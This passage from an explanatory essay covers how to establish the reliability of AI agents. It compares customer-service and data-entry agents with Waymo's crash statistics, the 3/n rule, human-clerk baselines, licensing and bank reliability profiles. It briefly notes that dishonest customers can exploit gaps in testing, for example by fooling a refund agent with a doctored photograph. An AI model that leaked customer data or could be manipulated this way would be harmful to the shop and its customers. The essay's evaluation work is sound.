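Restricting the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders would prevent the disclosure with far less effort than ruling it out by testing. Testing is then mainly for questions of judgement, such as whether a photograph shows a broken lamp, where a single mistake does less harm.

The 3/n rule also assumes that real cases resemble the tests. Dishonest customers break this assumption because they look for whatever the tests missed. If one of them discovers that the agent accepts a doctored photograph, others can use the trick hundreds of times, and a failure that was one in a million among honest customers happens daily. A new version of the language model also breaks the assumption, so the shop has to start counting again.

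### What robotaxis have that agents lack

Robotaxi companies have better evidence than this because they can count crashes on real roads. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles driven through June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This figure is useful because it compares Waymo with human drivers. A crash rate means little by itself, but a buyer, passenger or regulator can understand "far fewer than people have". For the comparison to be fair, the human figure has to reflect the roads and conditions in which Waymo operates, because human drivers crash at different rates in city traffic, on freeways and in snow. Human drivers also don't report many of their minor crashes to the police, which can make them look safer than they are. Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest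 in the result.

Deaths are the rarest outcome, and even 270 million miles are too few to show clearly that driverless cars cause fewer of them. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles that people drive. By the 3/n rule, a record of no deaths in 270 million driverless miles would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million, which is close to the rate for human drivers.

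Counting injury crashes also leaves out much of what went wrong in Waymo's service. The cars that stood in San Francisco's intersections during the power cut, and the one that passed a school bus in Austin, injured nobody. The figure also doesn't show whether the cars are Level 4. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver might have an equally good record, and a Level 4 car would still be Level 4 even if its record were terrible.

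### Comparing an agent with a clerk

A shop could build a similar baseline from the mistakes its own staff make. The rankings published by Banerjee and colleagues and by Li and colleagues score only AI models, not people doing the same tasks. A reader therefore can't tell whether a trained clerk would do much better than an agent that succeeds 68% of the time in customer support, or would also fail many of the tasks.

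Comparing automation with a person is in one respect easier for office work than for driving. A shop can give the same 1,000 past cases to its agent and to a clerk, but nobody can replay a stretch of traffic with a different driver. Two experienced employees could decide each case separately beforehand, with a third settling disagreements, and the shop could then grade both the agent and the clerk against those answers. For the data-entry agent, most of the answers would come from the suppliers' own statements.

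A thousand cases may not be enough. If the agent makes 10 mistakes and the clerk makes 20, the agent looks twice as good, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 15 if they were equally accurate. With 3,000 cases and the same error rates (30 mistakes against 60), the chance falls to about one in 700. The data-entry agent handles 400 invoices a night, so it would reach 3,000 in just over a week. A clerk would take much longer to enter them all again, but the company would have to do this only occasionally.

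The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A clerk might misread one date in 200, more or less at random. The agent might make the same number of mistakes over a year but put every invoice from one Italian supplier in the wrong month. The agent's mistakes do more damage to that supplier, but they are easier to fix once someone notices them.

### Whether a narrow agent could have a licence

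Critics object that drivers have licences and crashes leave a public record, while software agents have nothing similar. A driving test can be short because the examiner assumes that someone who handles a few junctions well will handle others too. That assumption is unsafe for agents, as the gap between retail and car insurance shows. Crash records are also partly independent of the carmaker, because police, hospitals and insurers see the results. If the refund agent pays a dishonest customer $80, nobody outside the shop has a reason to record it.

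A licensing test could work for narrow tasks. An examiner needs a defined job, a large supply of realistic cases and agreement on what counts as a mistake. The data-entry agent has all three. The refund agent has the first two, and its shop can settle most of what counts as a mistake by writing clear rules. But an open-ended coding agent's next assignment may be unlike anything an examiner has tried. A licence for agents would therefore have to cover one usage specification at a time, as if a driver needed a separate licence for each route.

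The Agent Reliability Profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks come close to this. The lowest level of assurance is based on the bank's own documents. Above that, the bank tests the agent in the environment where it works, and at the highest level an independent assessor runs the same tests. The scheme includes minimum standards, and an agent that fails a safety standard gets no Profile, however good its average performance. A separate Benchmarked Profile would report results under common conditions so that banks could compare their agents.

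Hsu and colleagues also let evidence refute the claim about autonomy. If a bank says that a person approves every important action, but the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the claim fails. J3016 would leave the level unchanged. Hsu and colleagues' stricter rule is more useful to a buyer, although passing such tests can't prove the claim true.

The proposal covers a single industry, and a bank could not learn from the proposed tests alone whether its staff make fewer mistakes than its agent. A shop could adapt the approach to refunds without waiting for a regulator, by having an outsider test the agent and a few clerks on the same cases each time the model changes. The shop would have little reason to publish the results if the clerks did better.
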